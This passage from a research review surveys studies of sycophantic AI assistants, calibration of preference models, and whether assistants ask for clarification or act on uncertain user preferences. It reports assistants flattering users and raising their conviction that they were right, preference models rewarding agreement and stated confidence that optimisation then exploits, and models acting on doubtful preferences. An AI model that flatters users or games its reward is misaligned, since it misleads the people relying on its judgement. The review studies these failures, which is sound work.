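The experiments above all measured outcomes within one session, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest had none. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

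People given the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood than people given the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their emotional well-being did not differ detectably.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when people easily feel understood by an AI, they judge their friends and family less favourably by comparison. People who used the neutral assistant felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For people who used the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and a difference of 0.19 points is small. The ratings people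 gave after each conversation accurately reflected a pleasant experience but poorly predicted any lasting benefit.

### From a high rating to a preference

Each person in the *Science* experiments tried only one version of the assistant, so the sycophantic version's higher average rating does not mean that most people would choose it. The spread of answers in the live chat implies that a random user of the sycophantic version would be keener to return than a random user of the critical one only about 59% of the time.

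Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of assistant and then pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People may prefer a sycophantic assistant because they mistake its flattery for an impartial opinion. Participants in the *Science* experiments often called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair". Someone who wants an impartial opinion and thinks she has received one may rate it highly without wanting to be flattered.

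In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic assistant. Some of them saw a banner warning that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered willingness to return to the assistant by 0.15 standard deviations. Sycophancy had raised it by roughly 0.3 in the *Science* live chat, so the warning may remove about half of the extra appeal.

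But the warning did not reliably change what people concluded about the conflict. Sycophancy had raised their conviction that they were right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and the warning lowered it by 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. A fall in approval is therefore poor evidence that users have begun to resist an assistant's influence.

### From a preference to a harm

People who knowingly prefer reassurance are not necessarily making a mistake. A woman who has just left a bad marriage may know the arguments against her decision and not want to hear them again that evening. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users valued validation as emotional support or as a way to explore ideas without being judged, while others worried that it would reinforce bad decisions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level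 AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats validation as a matter of degree and notes that the right amount can build rapport and comfort in emotional conversations. Meng's letter warned that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic.

The *Science* experiments do not fully answer this. In the imagined conflicts, the consensus was that the person had behaved badly, so participants who became more convinced they were right moved away from that consensus. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have blamed themselves too much, and feeling more justified and less obliged to apologise could have been an improvement for them. The result is still worrying, because the assistant defended people whatever they had done and so could not help them tell whether they owed an apology.

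A warm tone did not affect people's judgement, which suggests that an assistant could avoid much of the harm by sympathising with someone's feelings without endorsing what she did. People might still approve of it less, however. Naveed and Fain told their objective persona to be respectful, but people found it less respectful than the others. Their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so it is unclear whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the persona expressed it.

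None of these experiments asked people to rate the advice again after they had acted on it. In Claude's usage records, approval was well below average once users regretted what they had done, so a second rating might differ greatly from the first. A second rating would also help distinguish a user who wanted reassurance for one night, and is still glad of it, from one who lost a friend because an assistant told him he had nothing to apologise for.

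## Tests of how well models' confidence about preferences matches accuracy

Researchers can test how well a model predicts people's choices, whether or not those choices reflect people's interests, by comparing the model's probabilities offline with choices people have already made. The results range from nearly perfect calibration to confidence that is almost as high when the model is wrong as when it is right. Models do best when developers train them on the kind of choice they will be tested on and the test data is similar to the training data. Even then, a probability that is right on average can be far off for a particular person or question.

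### From scores to probabilities

A preference model converts the difference between two replies' scores into P, the probability that a person will choose the higher-scoring one. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If one reply scores 3.20 and another 2.35, the difference is 0.85 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 70%. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, so a score means little by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a preference model partly by its accuracy and calibration on comparisons held out from training.

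Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose ten people compare the two replies and seven choose the first. The average penalty is:

loss = −0.7 × ln(P) − 0.3 × ln(1 − P)

This penalty is lowest when P is 0.7, so training stops pushing the scores apart once they differ by 0.85. But developers often reduce the ten votes to one label, the majority's choice. The penalty is then −ln(P), which keeps falling as P approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A real model can't fit every comparison separately, which weakens this effect, but majority labels still encourage overconfidence about contested questions.

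### Anthropic's early preference models

Anthropic's 2022 preference models, described earlier, were well calibrated or slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues tested this by holding back 35% of the comparisons, grouping them by score difference, and checking how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring reply.

The test was fairly easy. The held-back comparisons came from the same crowdworkers and the same kinds of assistant as the training data. Bai and colleagues had left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the test had few near-ties, where a good model should be least sure.

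*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a model calibrated on one set of comparisons may be miscalibrated on another. For example, Microsoft's relevance scores were well calibrated until filters changed which ads the scores applied to.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested preference models on a popular benchmark and found that calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy.

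### When people disagree

Anthropic's test could not show whether a model recognises questions on which people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four judgements each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. People disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

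Most of the disagreements did not come from careless judging. Length contributed to about 40% of the disagreements in the samples that the researchers read. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people reasonably differed over which they wanted. Other disagreements arose because the request was ambiguous and each reply answered a different reading of it. Factual or other errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

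A well-calibrated model would give two replies similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identified these contested pairs. They also tested a language model as a judge, which could pick a winner or declare a tie.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picked a winner when people agreed on one | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Judge picked a winner when people disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
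| Judge picked a winner when most people called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Detection of contested pairs, ordinary preference models (AUC) | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Detection of contested pairs, best model of the spread (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The ordinary preference models had an AUC slightly below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, so the score gap did not help predict when people might disagree.

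This is compatible with Anthropic's good calibration. Suppose everyone agrees with a model's choice in half of all pairs, people split evenly on the other half, and the model assigns its choice a 75% probability every time. The model is perfectly calibrated overall because people agree with it 75% of the time, but it is 25 percentage points overconfident on the contested pairs and 25 points underconfident on the rest.

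Training on every vote reduced the models' confidence but didn't solve this problem. On the MultiPref pairs where people agreed, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for a model trained on all the votes. Across all pairs, both models matched individuals' choices about 65% of the time. That suggests training on majority labels made the model overconfident, as the loss formula would predict, although Zhang and colleagues did not report calibration errors. Neither model could identify which pairs were contested.

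The better-performing models estimate both how good people think a reply is on average and how much their opinions vary. If everyone rates one reply 3 out of 5, while half rate another 1 and half rate it 5, the two replies have the same average but different spreads. On MultiPref, a model that learned the spread chose the preferred reply about as accurately as the ordinary models did. It was only modestly good at detecting disagreement, so a developer could use it to flag some contested questions but would miss many.

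Training assistants on the judge's scores could also make them less likely to ask for clarification. When prompts were ambiguous, the judge gave replies that asked for clarification an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several interpretations.

### Preference data that reward agreement

A model can also correctly predict which reply people will choose while misjudging which is better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which qualities led crowdworkers to prefer a reply in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of new cases, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference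 model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but not always the top one, and truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two replies were otherwise equal, agreeing with the user would raise that chance from 50% to about 56% at most. This advantage is small in one comparison, but training can reinforce it over many thousands of comparisons.

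A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), narrows this finding. It examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Winning replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The data seem to reward unwarranted agreement only in some situations. This may help explain why, in the test from *Who's in Charge?* described earlier, a newer Anthropic preference model neither favoured nor penalised replies that took over a user's judgement.

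Preference models can also reward a reply for stating high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another. The preference models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. Assistants trained on human preferences reported high confidence much more often than their earlier versions did.

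Leng and colleagues then trained a preference model to reward high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered one assistant's ECE on a set of maths problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. These experiments measured confidence about facts. An assistant that learns to sound certain about facts might also sound certain about what a user wants, but Leng and colleagues did not test that.

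### Learning the spread of opinion

If majority labels encourage false certainty, developers can instead train a model to predict what share of people will prefer each reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to do this as judges. Their most successful method needs only one vote per comparison and gives the judge this reward:

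reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to a voter preferring a reply, and y is 1 if the voter did prefer it and 0 if not. If 70% of voters prefer the reply, a judge that assigns 100% scores 0.70 on average, while one that assigns 70% scores 0.79, the highest possible average. The judge therefore learns to report the true split, even though each vote is only 1 or 0.

| | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
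|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.185 | 0.102 |
| Average squared error in the predicted share | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.089 |
| Same verdict after swapping the order of the replies | 73% | 89% | 50% | 90% |

Before training, Qwen's verdict changed half the time when the researchers swapped the two replies, so its confidence often depended on which reply came first. Training removed most of this order effect. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant without retraining it, lowered Gemma's ECE more than training did, to 0.083, but it predicted the share of votes less accurately.

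Li and colleagues simulated the voters in this experiment with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it randomly chosen personas to vary its answers. The results show that a judge can learn the spread of opinion in a simulated population, which may be simpler than the spread in a real one. On a separate set of about 1,000 comparisons, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three human experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test did not measure whether the judge's probabilities matched the experts' disagreements.

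### Predicting one person's choices

A deployed system usually has to predict what one user wants rather than what share of a population would agree. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, tested this kind of individual prediction on RTL.lu, a Luxembourg news site where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers gave a language model between 3 and 72 of a reader's past reactions and asked it to predict the next one. They used the probabilities it assigned to "like" and "dislike" as the measure of its confidence.

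They tested the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Ministral 3 before and after training on 57,185 reactions. The test covered 13,759 reactions from 783 readers whose data was not used in training. They compared the models with a simple rule that used each reader's past share of likes as the probability of another like.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
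|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| 3B model, untuned | 49.1% | 0.165 | 66% | 65% |
| 8B model, untuned | 53.6% | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
| 3B model, tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 73% | 64% |
| 8B model, tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

The untuned models did worse than both the simple rule and always predicting a like, which would be right about 61% of the time. The larger model's average confidence was 73.6%, 20 points above its accuracy. Its ECE was also 20 points, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Its confidence was nearly useless for spotting mistakes, since it was only 3 points lower when the model was wrong than when it was right.

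Making the model larger improved its accuracy but worsened its calibration. Giving the untuned 8B model a longer history made it more accurate but less confident, so its confidence did not reflect how much information it had about the reader. After tuning, both accuracy and confidence rose with longer histories.

Training on the task nearly eliminated the calibration error. The tuned 8B model was still 66% confident on average when it was wrong, but that isn't a fault in itself, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives every prediction 75% is also 75% confident in the ones that fail. Schwager and colleagues warn that good calibration makes a system more attractive for targeting individuals.

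The untuned models may have failed partly because of how this test was set up. The models were small, most comments were in Luxembourgish, and the researchers left out the articles the comments appeared under. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time without tuning, but its developer does not give outsiders the probabilities needed to measure its calibration.

Other untuned models are overconfident about facts too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions and found that they were 88% confident on average but 79% accurate. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed how long someone would live and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. Models that reason before answering were 53.5% confident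 on average and succeeded 54.2% of the time, while the others were 66.5% confident and succeeded 52.8% of the time.

Lifespans, like people's choices, depend heavily on chance, so an uncertain outcome does not by itself prevent good calibration. But the models could draw on widely published statistics about lifespans, and nothing similar exists for one reader's opinion of a comment.

#### How much people differ

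The harm from ignoring differences in users' preferences depends on how large those differences are. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated their size from 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous replies from two models. Accuracy mattered most to the average user, but tastes in style varied widely. An estimated 42% of users preferred replies without tables, 46% disliked emoji and 9% preferred shorter replies.

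A system that predicted the average preference for every user would be roughly calibrated but wrong about most individuals. For example, adding a table raises a reply's score for the average user by 0.16 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which gives it a 54% chance of beating an otherwise identical reply. But the effect has a standard deviation of 0.78 across users, so someone one standard deviation above the average would choose the table 72% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below would choose it 35% of the time.

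Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a system that chooses among replies from ten models, and compared its choices with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. Users would prefer the system's choice 54% of the time if it were based only on the prompt, and 65% if it were also based on exact information about their tastes. Ten past choices by a user were enough to achieve 29% of the possible gain from that information, and 40 choices achieved 58%.

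These win rates are predicted from the estimated preferences, not measured from new votes, and they assume that each person's tastes are stable. Arena links few votes to the same person, so the data can't distinguish someone who always dislikes tables from someone who disliked one on a particular day. If much of the variation is day-to-day, 40 past choices would reveal less about a person than the simulation suggests, and a system that treated them as a stable taste would be overconfident.

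Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report even larger differences among 115 active Arena users. The researchers ranked up to 20 models by each user's votes. The average correlation between these individual rankings and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method, but 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that overall rankings do not reflect most users' preferences.

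The data are too sparse to support such a strong conclusion. The average user made about 59 comparisons, or roughly six per model if spread evenly over 20 models. With six comparisons, chance alone gives a model's share of wins a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so people with identical tastes would produce quite different rankings. The two methods also gave widely different results from the same votes, which is another reason to treat the individual rankings as rough estimates.

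### When the score becomes a target

Models were best calibrated in tests where they had trained on the kind of choice they were predicting, the data resembled their training data, and the replies had not been written to score highly with them. The last condition fails when an assistant is trained with a preference model, because the assistant learns to write whatever that model scores highly. High scores then increasingly reflect the preference model's mistakes, for the same reason that the highest of 100 estimated click rates tends to be too high.

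Anthropic's 2022 preference models showed signs of overconfidence. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs of replies that both scored highly, the models became less accurate as the scores rose. Some of this decline is harmless, because two good replies are hard to tell apart and a calibrated model would score them similarly. But calibration also worsened at higher scores, and the models became unreliable as training pushed the assistant towards much higher scores. Bai and colleagues therefore trusted the models' probabilities only within the range of scores they had tested. They also collected new comparisons of the latest assistants' replies and retrained the preference model about once a week, which kept its training data closer to the replies it had to judge.

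The effect of optimisation also depends on what the preference model rewards. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select the best of several replies. Choosing from more replies increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. When the user in the conversation explicitly asked for truthful answers, the same model selected more truthful replies. The model could therefore recognise the truth to some extent, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect this.

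Offline tests leave out other difficulties of real use. The Arena data include only people who chose to vote, and the Luxembourg data include only comments that drew a reaction. Schwager and colleagues also excluded the most active fifth of readers. They split training and test data by person rather than by date, so the ECE of 0.006 doesn't show how long the calibration would last as readers and topics changed.

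These datasets also record only what people thought when they chose. In most of these tests, the model only had to compare finished replies or predict a reaction, but an assistant must also decide when to act on its best guess and when to ask.

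## Tests of whether assistants ask or act when preferences are unclear

One way to judge an assistant's confidence is to see whether it acts or asks. Meta researchers tested eight models and found that they usually acted on a remembered preference even when the user had given them reason to doubt it, although they could usually pick out a better reply when offered one. In logs of real conversations, assistants seldom ask for clarification. It is less clear that they should ask more often, because human helpers in one dataset asked just as rarely, and a question can have drawbacks beyond interrupting the user.

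### What people want when a preference is in doubt

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who normally books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she says she might spend more this time but hasn't decided. An assistant could keep listing three-star hotels or first ask whether she wants to stay at that level.

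Dey and colleagues sort remembered preferences into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and not contradicted it, and uncertain if the evidence for it is thin or ambiguous. It is revised if newer evidence conflicts with the user's earlier statements but the user has not yet said what they now want.

The researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages to find out how people want an assistant to respond in each state. Three annotators judged each dialogue and chose the reply they preferred.

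| Strategy people preferred | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Drop the old preference and adjust | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Annotators clearly wanted the assistant to act on established preferences and not on the others, but they agreed much less about what it should do instead. For uncertain preferences, 55% chose a reply that asked or checked, while 27% chose one that offered options. Dey and colleagues therefore count the middle three strategies as suitable for uncertain preferences, and all but the first as suitable for revised ones. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they did not have to answer the assistant's questions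 themselves.

### Models that recognise doubt and act anyway

Dey and colleagues had a language model play 250 invented people, 50 in each of five languages, over 10 to 14 sessions each. Each preference changed on a preset schedule, so the researchers knew its state at each of the 25,006 turns they tested. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, responded to these turns in two tests. In the first, they chose from four replies, two of which were suitable. In the second, they wrote their own replies, and a panel of three language models identified each reply's main strategy. The table gives averages over the eight models.

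| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a suitable reply | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Wrote a suitable reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the old preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Wrote a suitable reply when told which strategy to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Simulated user accepted the model's own reply | 59.0% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
| Simulated user accepted the reply when the model was told the strategy | 60.2% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

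The 83% for established preferences is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that always acted on what it remembered would score 100% there and 0% in the other two states. The results for uncertain preferences are more informative. The models picked a suitable reply 82% of the time but wrote one only 37%, and in most of their unsuitable replies they acted on the old preference.

Picking is easier than writing, since random picks would be right half the time. If the models identified the right answer in a share k of cases and picked at random in the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.824 for uncertain preferences, so k is about 65%. The same calculation gives 67% for revised preferences and 81% for established ones. After this rough correction, the gap between picking and writing disappears for established preferences but is still 28 points for uncertain ones and 19 for revised ones.

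The models could often tell when a question or a check was needed, but they tended not to ask or check unprompted. They nearly always wrote a suitable reply when told which strategy to use, so a lack of writing skill does not explain the gap.

Many replies mixed strategies, for example by recommending a three-star hotel and then asking whether it was acceptable. If a reply counts as suitable when any part is suitable, the score for uncertain preferences rises to about half, so strict marking explains only some of the shortfall.

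These scores depend on the assistant's strategy, not on whether its guess was right. If the woman did want a three-star hotel again, an assistant that listed them would still fail. The results show that models act on doubtful preferences more often than people would like, but not how often this leads to a wrong answer.

Preferences are also probably unclear far more often in the benchmark than in ordinary use. Only 23% of the benchmark's turns involve established preferences. If 95% of the preferences that come up in real conversations are established, always acting without asking would be appropriate 95% of the time.

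Simulated users may also hint at their preferences more clearly than real users do, and language models both wrote the conversations and judged the replies. People who checked 500 of the dialogues picked a suitable reply 92% of the time, so the labels made sense to humans. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and they may ask more. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, already wrote suitable replies for 62% of uncertain preferences, compared with 22% for the weakest, Qwen3-8B.

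### Attempts to close the gap

Changing the prompt hardly helped. Dey and colleagues tried explaining the strategies to the models, listing each preference with its correct state, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and giving worked examples. They also tried generating five replies and keeping the best. The worked examples had the largest effect, raising the share of suitable replies by 3.5 points for uncertain preferences and 4.7 for revised ones, but lowering it by 3.4 for established ones. The models became more cautious in general, but not much better at limiting caution to the cases that needed it.

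Listing the correct states changed the scores by less than one point. A model could be given a note that a preference was uncertain and still act on that preference.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the internal activity of four open models, which outsiders can examine. From this activity, a simple classifier could identify the state of the preference 80.5% of the time (chance was 33%) and the strategy the model was about to use 70% of the time (chance was 20%). But the two signals were almost unrelated, and removing or amplifying the preference signal barely changed which strategies the models used. The models seem to hold the relevant information without using it to choose a strategy, although these tests could have missed some way it influences the choice.

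Training worked better. Rewarding the four open models for suitable, well-made and acceptable replies raised their average share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the strategy signal inside the model to the choices people had made in the human study raised it to 65.5%. After both rewards, the simulated users still accepted only 48% of replies, up from about 36% before training. These averages cover all three states, so they do not show how much of the gain came where the preference was unclear.

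Since models follow a supplied strategy so well, a developer could have a separate program choose the strategy at each turn. But the supplied strategy in the test was always suitable, and a real program would sometimes choose badly.

### When a life event changes a preference

In the Meta tests, users gave some sign that their preferences had changed, but an assistant may hear only about the cause of a change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never tells the assistant about the new preference. According to the paper's survey of earlier benchmarks, PrefEval tests whether models follow preferences that stay fixed. Newer benchmarks include changes. STALE, for example, covers memories that later events make invalid without anyone saying so.

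HorizonBench has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation history. When a preference has changed, one of the five answers matches the old preference, so researchers can measure how often models choose it. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the history.

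All 25 models showed signs of relying on outdated preferences, but the effect was small. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. They were only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors must have had other causes.

A smaller test gives stronger evidence that models fail to infer changes. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models answered 27% and 58% correctly, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. People could usually infer the change without that sentence. When three people saw the old preference and the user's messages about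 the event, at least two of them chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

Memory tools did not solve the problem. Searching the history for the ten most relevant messages lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52% to 40–42%, because a conversation about a new job may not mention the preference that the job changed. The two newer models were told to write notes and record any changes, but they scored lower with this method than when they read the conversations directly.

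The models in this benchmark had to answer and could not ask, although asking may often be the best response. To set a realistic rate of change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Major events such as a career change might have larger effects. An assistant that assumed a broad shift in tastes after every new experience would usually be wrong, and one that never allowed for a shift would sometimes be badly wrong, but an assistant can avoid both mistakes by checking with the user.

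### How often assistants ask in real conversations

Assistants rarely seek clarification in ordinary use. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages in logs from WildChat, which covers several OpenAI models, and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistants sought clarification in about 2% of their turns, while users did so in about 6% of theirs.

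Shaikh and colleagues describe language models as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But users and assistants have different roles. In MultiWOZ, a dataset in which people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns.

The human assistants nevertheless seem to have understood users better. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 3% of their turns with human assistants and 18% with AI ones. The human assistants also asked more follow-up questions, which seek further details instead of resolving an ambiguity. Users of human assistants asked 1.7 times as many of these questions as the assistants did, while users of AI assistants asked 15.6 times as many as the AI did. The AI assistants more often covered several possibilities at once, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the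 human assistants. The tasks differed between the datasets, which could explain some of these gaps.

Shaikh and colleagues also collected 1,740 real opening requests, some of which needed a question from the assistant. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but took the appropriate step in only 2% of the others. The researchers had chosen the requests with a forecasting model that was modestly better than chance, so some of the "needed" questions may not have been necessary. When they used the same kind of forecast to tell a small model when to ask, its overall score reached 54%, compared with about 23% for the unaided models. As in the Meta tests, the model could ask when told to.

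People also often guess when a phrase is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which experts had marked spatial phrases as ambiguous. The human participants asked about none of these phrases and acted on an assumption instead. Models that reason before answering asked more questions than earlier models. A low rate of questions therefore does not by itself show overconfidence, since a listener may have good grounds for a guess.

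### Coding agents

A coding agent that misunderstands a request early on can waste a lot of work if it runs for a long time before returning to the user. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time, and that only about one run in a thousand lasted more than 40 minutes. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

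Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only some of the stops concerned what the user wanted. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of all stops and sought to clarify a vague request in 13%. In many others, it stopped to gather test results or to get passwords or other access.

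*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic reported. The difference may come from the kinds of users, the dates or the way each team counted a request for clarification. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Someone who reports that a program crashes may have been understood perfectly, so the 46% doesn't measure how often the agent misread preferences.

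How much an agent should ask also depends on the kind of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Most users probably don't want to choose which file to edit first. They are more likely to care about the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 30% of those.

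The number of questions an agent asks also doesn't measure whether it asked the right ones. *CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of deciding when a coding agent should ask. Agents that decided for themselves often failed to ask necessary questions. Another method generated several versions of a program and asked about differences in their behavior, which produced many unnecessary questions. Filtering out questions that didn't matter gave a better balance between missed and unnecessary questions for all four agents tested.

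### What a question costs

Under the rule described earlier for acting or asking, an agent needs less certainty when a wrong guess would do little harm, as is often the case in coding. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic examined appeared irreversible. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users often pushed back, yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Developers seem to tolerate wrong guesses that they can see and correct.

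Some users also want a direct answer even when their request is unclear. Under uncertainty, GPT-5.4 wrote suitable replies more often than any other model in the Meta tests, but the simulated users accepted only 52% of its replies. They accepted 66% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.7, although only 45% of its replies were suitable. Dey and colleagues suggest that a less suitable reply may still satisfy someone who wants a direct answer. But overall, the simulated users accepted more replies when the researchers told models to use a suitable strategy.

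*SWE-Clar* (2026) tested agents that built software from incomplete instructions. Two models produced better software when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could ask throughout. One possible reason is that late answers repeatedly changed how the agents understood the task and what they had decided.

#### Less checking after a question

Questions can also make people check an assistant's work less carefully. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, one answer proposed a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

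People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each of the assistant's answers, compared with 81 seconds for the other participants, and accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39%.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant fit its answers to people's preferences. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers (76% versus 61%). But they accepted flawed plans more often when the flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%), and they pointed out the flaw less often (23% versus 37%). People who had told the assistant whether they wanted to install the lock themselves may have assumed that it had got the rest of the installation right.

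An assistant can instead show people what it has inferred and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with about 450 people choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and another 449 choosing films. After each choice, the system stated its inferences in plain words, for example that the person likes emotionally rich films, and people could confirm, remove or change them. These corrections improved the system's predictions of choices it had not seen. The method depends on people reading the inferences more carefully than many participants in the smart-lock experiment read the assistant's answers.

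## What the evidence implies for safety through deference

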